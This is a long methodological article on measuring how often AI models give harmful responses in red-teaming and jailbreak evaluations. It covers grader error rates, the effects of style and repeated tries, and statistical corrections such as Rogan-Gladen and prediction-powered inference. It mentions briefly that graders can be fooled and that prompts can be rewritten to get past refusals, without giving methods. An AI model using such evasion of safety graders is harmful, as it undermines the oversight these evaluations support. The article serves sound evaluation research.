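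The original mix was far from equal, but the percentages in the March 2026 version of the paper appear to be swapped. It gives 1,437 harmful items as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, yet 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The researchers also say that counts fell as the harm score rose. If the percentages are swapped, roughly one in five of the items StrongREJECT flagged was harmful. Anyone quoting the split should check the latest version.

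Wan and colleagues' comparison is useful because their first author labelled all 1,040 responses to one attack, with no screening. The eight evaluators agreed with one another on 928 responses and split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. The paper reports the number of false positives and false negatives for four of the evaluators, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

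| Evaluator | Missed, of 48 harmful | False alarms, of 992 harmless | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 98% | 69% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 97% | 60% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92% | 22% |
| Flagging nothing | 48 | 0 | 95% | – |

None of these graders is close to a coin flip over the whole set. On the 112 disputed responses, the counts imply an accuracy of about 80% for the HarmBench classifier and about a third for OpenAI Moderation, while labelling all 112 harmless would have scored 65%. The coin-flip description therefore fits only some graders on some hard cases, but the hard cases contain most of the harmful responses and so largely determine the reported rate.

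These labels come from one annotator and cover two fairly old models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The study also shows that the scoring cutoff needs validating along with the grader. For one set of responses scored from 1 to 5, the harmful rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only a score of 5 did.

Schwinn and colleagues also propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that graders judged most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. They selected the requests and measured accuracy on the same data, so the figure would probably be lower on new outputs. A benchmark of easily judged requests also leaves out subtler harms, which may be the ones testers most need to measure.

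### What multiplying by precision leaves out

Schwinn and colleagues correct for false alarms by multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, which gives the share of responses that are both flagged and harmful. This share excludes harmful responses that the grader missed. The study couldn't measure how many there were because people labelled only flagged outputs.

Gao measured both kinds of error on the 596 HarmBench responses, for the classifier and for three small open models prompted to judge whether the response complied with the request. The prompted models' recall ranged from 6% to 65%. The published counts imply that people labeled 270 of the responses (45%) harmful, and the last two columns are derived from those figures.

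| Grader | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report | Rate × precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| People | – | – | 45% | – |

Multiplying the classifier's figure by its precision brings it close to the human figure. The same correction hardly helps with the two Qwen graders, and it moves Phi's figure further from the human one, because Phi had more misses than false alarms. A tester who saw only Qwen2.5-7B's precision of 94% might think it was the best of the four graders.

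Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted graders, but the comparison used responses from the classifier's own validation set, which gave the classifier an advantage. The prompted graders were also small models, and Gao notes that the untuned prompt may explain part of their low recall. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, a prompted GPT-4o grader with written criteria came closest to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. It is safer to conclude that either type can do badly on new material.

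### How much style alone can change a verdict

To separate the effect of style from that of content, Eiras and colleagues took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. Any sizeable change in a grader's error rates was therefore due to style.

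| Grader | Misses, original | Misses, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Rewriting the same content as a story tripled the HarmBench classifier's misses, and rewriting it as news doubled them. Bulleted lists slightly improved every grader's accuracy. The test included only 50 harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are too many to be due to chance, but WildGuard's five extra misses and Llama Guard 3's three extra false alarms could be.

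Three graders raised fewer false alarms once the content was a story because they flagged less of everything. A tester who checked only precision might have concluded that they had improved.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 graders which of two responses was safer, or whether they were equally safe, using 2,303 pairs from models' answers to 576 prompts. In one test, the two responses were identical except for an added feature, such as an apology at the start, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the version with the apology by a net 97 percentage points. Command R favored the version without it by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

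These figures come from near-identical pairs, which exaggerate the effect. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate against another model by at most 15 points. The order of the two responses made a bigger difference, up to 29 points, though this doesn't apply to a grader that labels one response at a time. Rewording responses to make them longer changed win rates by less than 2.5 points. The bias towards longer answers that Google warns about therefore seems weak when the extra length adds nothing and the question is about safety.

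A 15-point shift is still enough to matter when two models have similar scores, and models differ in how often they apologise. The larger models agreed with human raters more often but were not consistently harder to sway, so agreement with people did not show which graders would resist these effects.

Anyone who tries to deceive a grader can raise its miss rate far above these levels, so error rates measured on ordinary output are a poor guide when someone has a reason to deceive it.

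### False successes from repeated tries

Many evaluations send a request several times and count the attack as successful if the grader flags any of the responses. A low false-alarm rate per response can then produce a high false-alarm rate per request. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the grader wrongly flags 1% of its responses. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The tester would report that the attack succeeded on about 63% of requests, when the true rate is zero.

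To keep that figure below 5%, the grader could wrongly flag no more than about one response in 2,000. Schwinn and colleagues tested an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, and for that attack the limit would be about one in 200,000. Few validation samples are large enough to show that a grader is that accurate.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same independent risk of a false alarm. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because the grader repeatedly misreads responses to certain requests. For a given average rate, clustering reduces the number of requests with at least one false alarm. If all the false alarms came from 2% of the requests, the tester would report at most 2% instead of 63%. A validation sample with several responses to each request would show how much the errors cluster.

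The number of tries also limits which results can be compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities. A success rate after 100 tries and a success rate after one try are unlike quantities, even with the same grader. On Gemma 3 1B, the attack that used heavy sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied the rates by the grader's precision.

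That correction is rough, because precision applies to a single response and the success rate applies to a whole request. A request with five flagged responses is a real success if any one of them is harmful, which is more likely than the precision of a single flag suggests. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps most if a person reads them, because five flags caused by the same grader error are no better evidence than one.

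### When errors differ between the systems being compared

Testers often care more about which of two models is safer than about the exact rate of unsafe responses. A flawed grader can still rank the models correctly if its error rates are the same for both. The reported difference is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, a true gap of 10 points is reported as 8.7.

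Differential error, where the grader's error rates differ between the systems, removes that protection. Suppose the toothache tester compares two models that both give harmful responses 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of those for each model. The first model refuses briefly, and the grader's specificity is 97%. The second discusses doses at length while declining to recommend one, and the specificity drops to 92%. The reported rates are:

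- First model: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.4%
- Second model: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 12.1%

With 2,000 responses from each model, the gap is about five standard errors. A significance test would all but rule out chance, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the second model is more dangerous.

Wan and colleagues found errors of this kind in real data. By human labels, their attack succeeded on 4.2% of responses from Llama 2 and 5.0% from Llama 3, a gap that chance could easily produce. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI Moderation. Llama 3 therefore looks more robust than Llama 2 under HarmBench but less robust under OpenAI Moderation.

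The two results come from different errors. The classifier caught 17 of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses but only 10 of Llama 3's 26. Of the 16 Llama 3 responses it missed, 14 were answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged about 2% of Llama 2's harmless responses and 7% of Llama 3's. Nearly all the Llama 3 responses it wrongly flagged were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, and it was apparently reacting to the mention of bombs. After a correction for multiple tests, only OpenAI Moderation's gap remained statistically significant.

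Differential error mainly threatens close comparisons, so large differences are much safer to rely on. The same study included a second, far more effective attack, and all eight evaluators scored it 58 to 91 points higher than the first.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, show that such errors can also favour one method over another. They compared seven ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answer to a factual question. They ranked the methods by AUROC, which measures how reliably a method gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, first using human judgements of correctness and then automated ones. The problem is the same whenever researchers use a grader to decide which of several methods works best.

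The effect was strongest for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions. Under the weakest graders, the method ranked first by human judgement came about sixth of seven on average, while the one ranked last came close to first, and its AUROC rose by 0.29 from a true value of 0.67. Under the best graders, both methods stayed close to their ranks by human judgement.

Mistakes unrelated to confidence couldn't have produced this result. If u is the share of the grader's "correct" labels that are right, and v the share of its "wrong" labels that are right, then random mistakes turn an AUROC of A into 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(u + v − 1). With u and v both at 90%, an AUROC of 0.92 drops to 0.84 and one of 0.69 drops to 0.65, so the order stays the same. For a poor method to gain 0.29, the grader's mistakes must have been correlated with that method's confidence scores. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work suggesting that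 answer length is one influence on both.

The researchers also found that a grader's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only roughly predicted how well the grader ranked the methods. Graders with similar F1 scores could rank the methods quite differently. The researchers concluded that testers should validate a grader on the comparison it will be used for, by checking whether human labels produce the same ranking. Of the 61 papers they reviewed that used automated judgements, only 14 had compared those judgements with human ones.

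### Drawing the validation sample

All of this argues for drawing the validation sample from the evaluation's own outputs. The sample should cover the models, kinds of harm and styles that occur there. One workable procedure is:

1. Write down the comparisons the evaluation will support, such as "model A is safer than model B on medical advice".
2. Read about 50 outputs from each model and list the styles that occur, for instance flat refusals, refusals with long explanations, lists, stories and garbled text. Write a simple rule for assigning each output to a style.
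3. Group all the outputs by model, kind of harm and style, and divide each group into flagged and unflagged responses.
4. Sample both parts of each group at known rates, taking more from the groups on which the planned comparisons depend.
5. Hide the model's name and the test condition from the raters, as well as the grader's verdict.
6. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each model, weighting each response by the inverse of its sampling rate. Then do the same for each kind of harm and each style.
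7. Repeat the planned comparison on the validation sample with human labels alone, and see whether the result points the same way.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of how models refuse, illustrates several of these steps. Its researchers drew 300 outputs from the conditions that supported their claims, and two raters labelled them in different orders, seeing only the request and the response. The researchers could compare the main grader with the raters on only 97 outputs, because they had not stored its individual verdicts for the rest. It matched the raters on 94.8% of those. But in one control condition, on an unusual type of model, the grader had reported a success rate of 32.3%, well above what the raters found. The overall agreement rate did not reveal this error. Testers should save every verdict, along with the grader's version, prompt and cutoff.

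Dividing the sample finely leaves few labels in each group. Two models, three kinds of harm and four styles make 24 groups, and with 20 harmless responses in each, the tester would need 480 labels for the harmless responses alone. A group of 20 with no false alarms is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of 14%. The tester can therefore detect only severe failures in individual groups, and has to pool groups to make finer comparisons. Even to compare two whole models, the tester would need about 320 harmless responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 97% and 92% specificity.

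When labels are scarce, having experts read the flagged responses is a good start. In the example with two equally harmful models, the grader flags 147 of the first model's 2,000 responses and 242 of the second's. Experts who read all 389 would confirm 90 harmful responses for each model, and the apparent difference would disappear. This check can't detect whether the grader misses more harmful responses from one model than from the other, as the HarmBench classifier did with the two Llama models, so some unflagged responses also need labels.

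For styles too rare to sample, the tester can rewrite responses that already have human labels, as Eiras and colleagues did. Once a rater confirms that the labels still apply, the tester can run the grader on the new versions. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software tool from the research organisation RAND, generates such tests. It also makes edits that change a response's meaning, to check that the grader's verdict changes when it should. In preliminary trials of four graders on four benchmarks, its developers found that no grader was reliable on all four.

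An evaluation needs fresh human labels when it covers a new model or a new kind of attack, or when its grader is updated. Regrading a fixed set of human-labelled responses after each grader update would catch a change as large as the one at MagicSchool, but checking how well the grader works on a new model requires outputs from that model.

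## Correcting a reported rate for measured grader error

A tester who has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate how many flags are false alarms and how many harmful responses the grader missed, then adjust the reported rate for both. The method comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to automated graders and adds a confidence interval.

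In the toothache evaluation, the grader flagged 160 of 2,000 responses, or 8%. The earlier table assumed that experts had read all 2,000. Suppose instead that the tester has only a separate validation sample of 300 responses. The grader flagged 90 of the 100 harmful ones and left 190 of the 200 harmless ones unflagged, so its measured sensitivity is 90% and its measured specificity is 95%.

### Deriving the correction

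Flags come from harmful responses that the grader catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong. If t is the true rate of harm, p the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then:

p = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains t gives:

p − (1 − Sp) = t × (Se + Sp − 1)

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

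t = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the reported rate minus the rate the grader would report if every response were harmless, here 8% − 5% = 3%. The denominator is the rate it would report if every response were harmful minus that same harmless rate, here 90% − 5% = 85%. The corrected rate is 3%/85%, or about 3.5%, less than half the reported 8%.

That makes about 71 harmful responses among the 2,000. The grader caught about 64 of them, so the other 96 flags were false alarms, and its precision was 40%. The same grader had a precision of 90% in the validation sample, where 90 of its 100 flags were right, because a third of that sample was harmful. A tester who multiplied the reported 8% by the validation precision would get 7.2%, about twice the corrected rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula avoids this mistake because it uses sensitivity and specificity, which, unlike precision,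 don't depend directly on the base rate.

The correction can also raise a rate. A grader's reported harm rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and too low when the true rate is above it. This threshold is 33% for the toothache grader and about 49% for Said and Sani's grader, which had error rates of about 13% in each direction. Said and Sani's grader flagged 64.8% of responses, and the correction raises that to about 70%.

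### Where the uncertainty comes from

The usual interval for the reported rate, 6.8% to 9.2%, only covers the luck of drawing these 2,000 prompts. The corrected rate also depends on the luck of drawing the 300 validation responses. Lee and colleagues combine the two in one variance:

Var(t) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of graded responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful validation responses. The first term is the sampling variance of the flagged rate. The second multiplies the variance of the measured specificity, Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀, by (1 − t)² because specificity affects only the harmless share of responses. When 96% of responses are harmless, a one-point error in specificity moves the expected flagged rate by nearly a full point. The third term does the same for sensitivity, which affects only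 the 3.5% of responses that are harmful. Dividing by the square of Se + Sp − 1 enlarges all three terms, because the correction divides every error in the flagged rate by Se + Sp − 1.

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the toothache example | Share of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which 2,000 prompts the tester drew | 0.0000368 | 14% |
| Specificity, from 200 harmless responses | 0.0002210 | 85% |
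| Sensitivity, from 100 harmful responses | 0.0000011 | Under 1% |

The terms add up to 0.000259. Dividing by 0.85² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 7.2%. The evaluation therefore supports a true rate below the reported 8%, but it can't distinguish a model that never gives a harmful answer from one that does so 7% of the time. The grader's precision is just as uncertain and could be anywhere from zero to about 80%.

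Grading more responses would hardly help. With an unlimited supply, the interval would still run from 0.1% to 7.0%. Specificity is what matters, as a few alternative values show:

| Specificity | Corrected rate, if sensitivity is 90% |
|---:|---:|
| 97% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 3.5% |
| 93% | 1.2% |
| 92% | 0% |

If the specificity is 92%, false alarms account for all 160 flags. The tester would have measured 92% if the grader had raised 16 false alarms on the 200 harmless responses instead of 10, and the 95% interval for the measured specificity (91% to 97%) includes it. By contrast, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 3.5% to 4.0%.

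The plain formula is unreliable when counts are small. If the grader had made no false alarms in the 200, the second term would be zero, as though the specificity were known to be exactly 100%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted version from veterinary research. It adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each validation group, adds about two flagged and two unflagged responses to the main sample, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. For the toothache example, the adjusted interval is 0% to 6.9%, after cutting off the part below zero.

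Both versions treat responses as independent. When responses come in groups, such as several responses to one request, a tester can use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a bootstrap to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs from different reviewers were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resampled 82 papers with all their pairs, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from their sampling distributions, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. For a safety evaluation, the tester would resample requests instead of papers.

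### Simulations and a test on real votes

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. Lee and colleagues tested whether the raw and corrected intervals do so by simulating a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They ran 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates between 0% and 100%, each with 1,000 graded responses and 200 validation responses. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate. The raw interval almost never contained it except at a few rates, presumably those near 75%, where this grader's misses and false alarms cancel out.

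The simulated grader had the same error rates in validation and in use, so the simulations confirm the statistics but don't test the assumption that those rates match. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They estimated the win rates of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and the human votes as the truth. In each of 100 trials, they randomly assigned 10% of the comparisons to validation and the rest to testing, so this test doesn't check the assumption either. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points from end to end.

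A correction that removes bias but adds this much noise can make a ranking worse. The six models had well-separated win rates, from 21% to 85%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the raw scores never put all six in the right order, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of trials. But with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of trials, and correcting them reduced that to 46%. When Lee and colleagues moved 40% of the comparisons into validation, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of trials and the raw scores in 61%. Both rates were below the 86% from GPT-4.1's uncorrected scores on the larger test set.

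### How to divide the human labels

Because the two error rates contribute so unequally to the uncertainty, a tester can narrow the interval by dividing the validation sample unequally between harmful and harmless responses. Lee and colleagues derive this rule for graders with high sensitivity and specificity:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

The tester first labels a small pilot, for example ten responses of each kind, to get rough error rates, then divides the remaining labels to reach this ratio. In the toothache example, the ratio is 11.5 × √0.5, or about 8. The 300 labels would cover 267 harmless responses and 33 harmful ones, reducing the margin of error from 3.7 points to 3.3.

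The rule uses the flagged rate in place of the unknown true rate, which is a poor substitute when most flags are false. Minimising the variance at the corrected rate of 3.5% gives about 20 harmless responses for each harmful one, so only 14 of the 300 would be harmful. That would narrow the margin by less than a tenth of a point, and 14 responses are too few to detect a serious drop in sensitivity, so the published rule is the better choice here. No division of 300 labels gets the margin down to 2 points. With the same 100 harmful responses, that would take about 1,200 harmless ones.

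The rule also assumes that the tester can get as many harmful and harmless responses as the validation sample needs. Harmless ones are easy to find, but the 2,000 toothache responses contain only about 71 harmful ones. A sample with 100 harmful responses must take some from another evaluation or use some written for the purpose, and the grader's sensitivity may differ on those.

### When people alone would do better

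Instead of labeling 300 validation responses, experts could label 300 responses drawn at random from the evaluation, and the tester could report the share they label harmful. At a true rate of 3.5%, the margin of error would be about 2.1 points, for an interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%. This is much narrower than the corrected interval of 0% to 7%, even though it doesn't use the 2,000 grader labels.

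Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader wins this comparison, assuming a large validation sample and unlimited grading. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the grader can win only if both exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, it wins if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and when both are 95%, it wins between 6% and 94%. For a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, both would have to be about 99%. The toothache grader has a sensitivity of 90%, so it would need a specificity of nearly 98%.

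They also placed seven current graders on this scale, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, using Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved the model Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though the stronger graders came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Preferences between two answers are harder to predict than many kinds of harm, so a harm grader may well be more accurate than these were. But a grader has the greatest advantage when the rate being estimated is near 50%, and most harm rates are far from that.

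The toothache tester can do better than either by having the experts read the 160 flagged responses, which replaces the uncertain specificity with a count. If they confirm 64 as harmful, the tester divides 64/2,000 by the sensitivity of 90% and gets 3.6%, with an interval of about 2.7% to 4.4%. Including the 100 harmful responses used to measure sensitivity, this takes 260 labels instead of 300. The result now depends heavily on the sensitivity estimate. If the grader caught only 60% of harmful responses in this evaluation, the true rate would be 5.3%, outside the interval.

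Other ways of combining the two kinds of label, such as prediction-powered inference, make different assumptions and often give narrower intervals.

### When the grader is barely better than chance

The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, so it is undefined when sensitivity and specificity sum to 1. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that such a test is as likely to flag a harmless case as a harmful one, so its flagged rate is the same whatever the true rate is and can't be used to recover it. When the sum is slightly above 1, the formula gives an answer, but a very unstable one. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

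*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports graders this weak on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46. The corrected 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The 40 to 50 human validation labels would have given an interval about 25 points wide on their own.

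A corrected rate can be further from the truth than the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the noise added by the correction can outweigh the bias it removes. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Se + Sp − 1) with its own interval, and making a weaker claim when this value is low.

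### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the measured false-positive rate. If the toothache grader had flagged 40 of the 2,000 responses, or 2%, the corrected rate would have been −3.5%. The notes to Ausvet's online calculator for disease surveys, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, describe such results as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

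Slightly negative estimates are normal when harm is rare. If the true rate is zero, about half of all corrected estimates will fall below zero by chance. A clearly negative estimate means that the grader makes fewer false alarms in use than it did in validation. With only 40 flags in 2,000 responses, and nearly all the responses harmless, its false-positive rate can't be much above 2%, even if it was higher in validation. Lee and colleagues' published code replaces negative estimates with zero, which hides this difference, so a tester should check the original estimate before reporting "0%".

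*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders that check AI agents handling transactions, concludes that a flagged rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is right when the grader's sensitivity is unknown. But if the tester knows that the sensitivity is 90% for this kind of response, zero flags in 2,000 responses would be strong evidence that the true rate is below about 0.2%.

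With long conversations, it is easy to combine rates that count different things, an error the same study identifies. Its sensitivity of about 20% was measured for patterns of failure, but its flagged rate counted individual turns, so putting both into the formula gives only a rough illustration. Evaluations that allow repeated tries need error rates per request for the same reason.

### When error rates change between validation and use

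Lee and colleagues describe their estimate as unbiased under distribution shift, but they mean only a shift in the true rate, with the grader's sensitivity and specificity unchanged. In their simulation of this, the true rate was 50% in the test data and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the validation data. The correction handles this kind of shift well, as the toothache example also shows. They acknowledge that it can fail if response length, style or type of prompt affects the grader differently in the two sets.

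Correcting a reported rate with error rates measured on different data can fail badly, as two studies of the HarmBench classifier show. On Gao's 596 responses, the classifier had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of about 85%. On the Llama responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, it flagged 3.2%. Correcting that 3.2% with the error rates from Gao's data gives an impossible rate of about −14%. The human labels gave 4.6%, which is far closer to the uncorrected figure. The two groups defined harm differently, but a tester who borrows published error rates faces the same problem.

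If the cause of the change is known, a tester can correct the flagged rate separately for each group of responses. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates for short and long responses, correcting the flagged rate in each group, and averaging the results weighted by group size. Each group needs its own harmful and harmless validation responses, so this is only practical for a few groups.

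Shared error rates do the most damage in comparisons between models. When a tester uses one sensitivity (Se) and one specificity (Sp) for both models, the correction divides the raw gap by Se + Sp − 1, which widens the gap and can never reverse it. If the grader's errors differ between the models and have put the wrong one ahead, the correction therefore widens a false gap. The two models in the earlier example both had a true rate of 5%, but their reported rates were 7.4% and 12.1%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 5.0% and 10.5%.

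Fiedler found this on real data, comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from Mistral Large, the grader, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The grader was close to useless on Gemma's answers, where Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

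On mathematics questions, the two models were almost exactly equal and the grader's quality did not differ significantly between them, but correcting both with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A non-significant difference in a validation sample is therefore weak support for sharing error rates when two models are close.

The same issue arises when a tester compares one model under two conditions. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with ordinary harmful prompts and with versions rewritten to get past refusals. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they report that their graders tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. If those rates are uncorrected and the graders were equally accurate in both conditions, the true increase is larger than the reported 7.6 points. With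 the toothache grader's error rates, the true increase would be 8.9 points. But if the graders' false-positive rate was about eight points higher on responses to the rewritten prompts, grader error could account for the entire increase. Only separate human labels for each condition could rule that out.

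## Choosing how much weight grader labels get beside human labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the grader's error rates. In the toothache example, it gave a wider interval than we would have got by having experts label 300 random responses and ignoring the grader. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead estimates the rate of harm from the human labels and uses the grader's labels to make that estimate more precise.

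### Adding the gap between human and grader labels

Suppose the tester runs another 300 prompts from the same pool, and both the experts and the grader label the responses. The experts call 12 of them harmful (4%). The grader flags 27 (9%), including 11 of those 12. It has already flagged 8% of the original 2,000, which no person has read. The basic estimate is:

rate = grader's rate on the 2,000 + (human rate on the 300 − grader's rate on the 300)

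This gives 8% + (4% − 9%) = 3%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, because the grader's systematic errors affect both of its rates equally and cancel out on average.

The combined estimate can still be too noisy to be worth using. If the true rate is 3.5% and the grader has the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity measured earlier, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.42 percentage points, compared with 1.07 for the 300 human labels alone. Adding the grader makes the estimate worse because its labels differ from the experts' on 5.2% of responses, while only 3.5% are harmful. The gap between grader and expert labels is therefore harder to estimate than the harmful rate itself.

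The remedy is to multiply both of the grader's rates by a weight, λ:

rate = human rate on the 300 + λ × (grader's rate on the 2,000 − grader's rate on the 300)

With λ at 1 this is the basic estimate, and with λ at 0 it is the human rate alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the value that minimises the variance:

λ = Cov(human, grader) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(grader)]

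Here n is the number of human-labelled responses and N is the number that only the grader has labelled. The covariance measures how much the two sets of labels vary together. If the grader's labels carry no information about the human labels, the covariance and the weight are both zero.

In the toothache example, the covariance is 0.0289 and the grader's variance is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. With n/N at 300/2,000, λ is 0.0289/(1.15 × 0.0736), or about 0.34. The estimate becomes 4% + 0.34 × (8% − 9%), or 3.7%. The grader flagged a larger share of the 300 responses than of the 2,000, so the 300 probably contained slightly more harm than usual, and the estimate moves down by about a third of the difference. The standard error falls to 0.90 points, about what 420 human labels would give without a grader.

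For yes/no labels, the covariance divided by the variance is the precision minus the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. That is about 40% − 0.4% here, and dividing by 1.15 gives the 0.34. A grader that is right on 95% of responses gets a weight of only about a third because most of its flags are wrong. The tester estimates λ from the same 300 labels instead of judging how trustworthy the grader is, but only about 11 of those labels will mark a response as harmful.

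### The limit on how many labels a grader can save

Adding grader labels makes the estimate more precise only up to a point. Unlimited grader labels would help as much as multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and grader labels. In the toothache example, ρ² is about 0.33, so the most grader labels could do is match the effect of having 1.5 times as many human labels. The standard error would then be 0.87 points, only slightly below the 0.90 from 2,000 grader labels.

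Dorner's group proved that no unbiased method can beat this limit if the labels are yes/no, people label a random sample, and the method doesn't model how the grader's errors depend on the prompt. They also proved that if the grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most a factor of two. This is their best-known result, and it gives the paper its subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

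Dorner and colleagues were considering new models that outperform the models grading them. In a safety evaluation, "success" means a harmless response, so the second condition has a different meaning and holds whenever the grader is no more accurate than one that flags nothing. This is common when harm is rare. The table shows four cases, all with a grader sensitivity of 90% and unlimited grader labels.

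| True rate of harm | Specificity | Grader's accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing | λ | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 95% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 3.5% | 95% | 94.8% | 96.5% | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 3.5% | 99% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 0.76 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 | 3.6 |

The theorem covers only the first two rows. Raising the specificity to 99% means the theorem no longer applies to the grader, and it triples the value of the human labels, so improving the rubric may save more expert time than grading more responses. In the first row, where one response in 200 is harmful, this grader helps only as much as 8% more human labels would, however many responses it grades.

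High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a grader's labels add anything to them. A grader that flags 4% of responses at random should get zero weight, but if 4% of responses are harmful, it will still agree with people on 92% of responses and report the right rate on average.

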